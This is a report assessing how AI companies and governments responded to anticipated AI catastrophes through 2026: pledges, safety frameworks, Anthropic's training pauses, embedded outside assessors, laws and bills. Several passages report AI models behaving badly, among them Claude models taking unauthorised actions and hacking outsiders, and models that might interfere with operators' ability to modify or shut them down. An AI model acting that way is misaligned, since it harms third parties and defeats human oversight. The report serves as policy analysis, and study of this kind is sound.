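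Companies fixed faults most thoroughly when outsiders could keep measuring them. Face analysis improved most on the task that auditors had tested, and some face recognition companies narrowed their accuracy gaps under NIST's repeated tests. This kind of pressure is limited because companies improve what the test measures. A repeated test is much harder to pass with a narrow fix if it uses new material, like the cricketers' photographs.

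Finding a fault early was not enough to get it fixed. Developers were the first to know that chatbots give false answers, yet every chatbot company still has this problem, and it is the oldest such fault in the table. In the two cases that moved fastest, a safe alternative was ready. OpenAI could switch back to an older model within a day, and California could take Waymo's cars off the freeway while the rest of the service continued. The same decision would be much more expensive for a company whose business and customers depended on a faulty system it could not replace.

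## What has been done about AI harms that have not yet happened

A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to complain, as ChatGPT's users did when it flattered them, or to sue, as bereaved parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI. Companies and governments therefore have to act on forecasts, tests and minor incidents, and they have done a good deal since 2023. An action is stronger evidence if the actor gave something up to take it, if outsiders can check it, if someone can enforce it, and if it came before serious harm. A promise that requires no sacrifice and that nobody can check or enforce is weak evidence of what a company will do once safety becomes expensive.

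### Pledges to governments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limitations and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

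The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on things they had other reasons to do. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. The average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives it as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores it describes.)

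These scores probably understate what companies did, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. But several companies' scores are too high, because they got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound even though they made no models that produce either. The study also has no scores from before the pledges or from companies that never signed, so it can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour.

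In May 2024 twenty companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025 that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework.

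*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's framework the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task explains only part of the shortfall.

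The frameworks were especially weak on the dangers that worry pessimists most. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on the risk of losing control of an AI system. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them helped write the benchmark, so another team might have been more lenient. They also scored documents rather than actions, and good plans on paper before Covid-19 turned out to be a poor guide to how countries performed.

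### Whether companies tightened or loosened their limits

A company can rewrite its own framework at any time. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why, and that missing records of changes made it hard to tell whether a company was making a sensible update or backing away from a commitment.

Anthropic has made the most important retreat. In the third version of its policy, from early 2026, it dropped its 2023 promise to pause, so it is no longer committed to slowing down or stopping on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. When Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed this among his criticisms in October 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company needed the flexibility (exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic published three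 more versions between 29 April and 8 July, each with a marked-up copy that lets outsiders see what changed (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic now relies more on regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. One goal was to become better than all the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has also promised a policy on the pace of its research by 15 January 2027. These goals are useful, but a company could meet all of them and still build a model that it can't make safe, a situation that Anthropic's old promise covered.

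OpenAI loosened its framework in a different way in April 2025, when it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. The reasoning is understandable, because one company's restraint achieves little if another sells the same capability. But if every company reserves this right, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

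Some changes broadened the frameworks. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind extended its own to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Overall, companies have widened the list of dangers they look for but weakened their promises about what they will do if they find one.

### Costly actions

Anthropic held back its own training twice in 2026. The first time, it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already done something similar. According to Calvin, Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were explained by a misconfiguration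 and were not evidence of misaligned goals. People often explain near misses this way, and it is encouraging that Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

No incident prompted the second pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and proposes principles for legislation. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to safety work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay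 could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The six-week delay will probably postpone the danger by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods while the new model is delayed.

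Another of Amodei's measures might achieve more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland calculated that if this rule applied throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same model of AI progress as Lifland, so their result is not independent support.

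The waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with each new model, but this effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would gain about four months, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

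A six-week delay could still hurt Anthropic. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short delay could lose a company much of its lead. A company can therefore make a large sacrifice that is still small compared with the danger. Investors seem not to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay would hurt the company, and shareholders may also have liked the attention to safety.

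It is also hard to confirm that the delay changed anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was about to use its computers for later stages anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve Anthropic's lead.

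In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed other sacrifices Anthropic had made, including strong filters against biological misuse and support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that these were large sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, which lets outsiders test the claim but also lets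 them train the model further and perhaps restore some of what Moonshot removed.

### Outside assessors

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates the chance that its models cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined part of the first report, from February 2026, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

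Anthropic published a second report in August. It raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse. Both admissions are embarrassing, and an outsider could hardly have forced the company to make them.

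Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment chapter for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not remove anything from it.

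If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance won't last as they improve. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more access this time and again agreed that the risk was low, but it also concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to its threshold for automated research among the policy revisions since February. A warning threshold is less useful if the company can change it and outside experts can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

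Outside assessors are getting closer access to AI companies' work. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026).

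METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the assessors could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Cotra thinks there is a more basic problem: talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make precise claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute.

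These arrangements resemble the peer inspections that American nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island, except that AI companies adopted them before an accident on that scale. Assessors can embarrass a company but can't order it to stop. Companies admit them voluntarily and could presumably end the agreements.

### Criticism from inside

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI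 replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

Resignations are a biased sample of staff opinion, because satisfied employees seldom publicly announce that they are staying. But many who stayed are worried too. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. They said that competition discouraged companies from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow all of them together did not exist.

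Shah expected that common knowledge of danger would hold the field back, and technical staff at these companies now seem close to having it. So far this has led to petitions, resignations and short delays. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice a fault and insist on fixing it properly.

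### Laws already in place

Governments have started to turn voluntary promises into legal duties. The table lists the main rules for developers of the most powerful models. Its details come from Stelling and colleagues, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Rule | In force | Main duties | Check or penalty |
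|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | Assess and reduce risks to society as a whole | Fines from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
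| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws address catastrophes that have not happened. Companies can show that they comply with the European rules by signing a code of practice, which lists loss of control over AI among the risks they must assess. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but it must still comply with the law.

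The American state laws mostly require companies to write a framework and follow it, but leave much of its content up to them. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that developers will do this. Calvin criticised the company for writing a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. Amodei defended this too as necessary flexibility.

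The fines are also small. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. None of the three states requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Requiring permission in advance may have helped American drug law to last.

### What Congress and regulators are considering

The stronger powers exist only in bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had made by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one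 Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Companies are trying to influence these laws. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would have required the government to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, and it would have overridden some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company agreed to rewrite part of it. Six weeks later Amodei proposed in his essay that the government be able to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models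 through an administrative process. This looks like a real concession, made after somebody leaked the draft.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new law from Congress. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had ordered both companies to hand over documents, reportedly including records of safety incidents, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026; Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The agency can punish a company that misled its customers about safety, but it might have little power over a company that has a dangerous model and is honest about it.

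### China and international agreements

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning weakens the common argument that American restraint is pointless because China does not take the danger seriously. But China has only announced a plan, and has not yet published a law to compare with Europe's.

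Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The phrase "where appropriate" could allow a company to sign the agreement without ever accepting outside testing.

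The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's essay. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it does not require either country to slow AI development. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable.

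### Faster responses to a faster hazard

| Action | Cost to companies | Can outsiders check it? | Binding? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul pledges | Mostly low | Partly | No | Before serious harm |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Several weeks | Hardly | No | After incidents |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Hardly | No | Before serious harm |
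| Moonshot's removal of hacking material | A sixth of the improvement on one test | Yes | No | Before serious harm |
| Embedded assessors | Loss of some secrecy | Partly, because of redactions | By agreement | After incidents |
| European and state laws | Low to moderate so far | Partly | Yes | Before serious harm |
| Paris Call | Very low | Hardly | No | After incidents |

No single one of these actions was expensive, binding and easy to check. The most expensive ones were voluntary, and the binding ones have so far required little that careful companies were not already doing. But they all came before a catastrophe, so people who predicted that nobody would act until it was too late have been wrong on that point.

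Whether institutions are acting faster on AI than they did on lead or asbestos depends on the starting date. Europe's rules took effect less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, which is quicker than the four years between the first warning about CFCs and the American ban on most spray cans. But the CFC interval starts with a scientific warning, so a fairer comparison would start with a warning about AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano and others, described ways in which AI systems might cause accidents, nine years before Europe's rules took effect. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in *Science* that people might be unable to stop a machine whose purpose was not the one they wanted. Counting from then, the first binding rules took 65 years, longer than for leaded petrol.

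The early start dates are a little unfair to governments, since nobody could have written a useful law about language models in 1960. Counting from 2016 seems more reasonable. By that count, the first binding rule took nine years, which is longer than for CFCs but shorter than for the other three earlier hazards. This compares only the time to a first rule, and nothing has happened yet with AI that is equivalent to rich countries almost ending CFC production.

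Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company's best tests of whether models can do AI research no longer distinguish between models, because the models score too high. If so, models have become too capable for one of the tools the company uses to decide when to be careful.

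Judging by the evidence from 2026, institutions are more willing to act on a predicted danger than the histories of lead and asbestos would suggest, but AI is advancing fast enough to cancel much of the benefit. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes that the danger is close. Legislators have time to strengthen the laws now coming into force if it is decades away, as they did with drug law between 1938 and 1962. But if Christiano is right about how soon superintelligence might arrive, it could come before Illinois's first audits.
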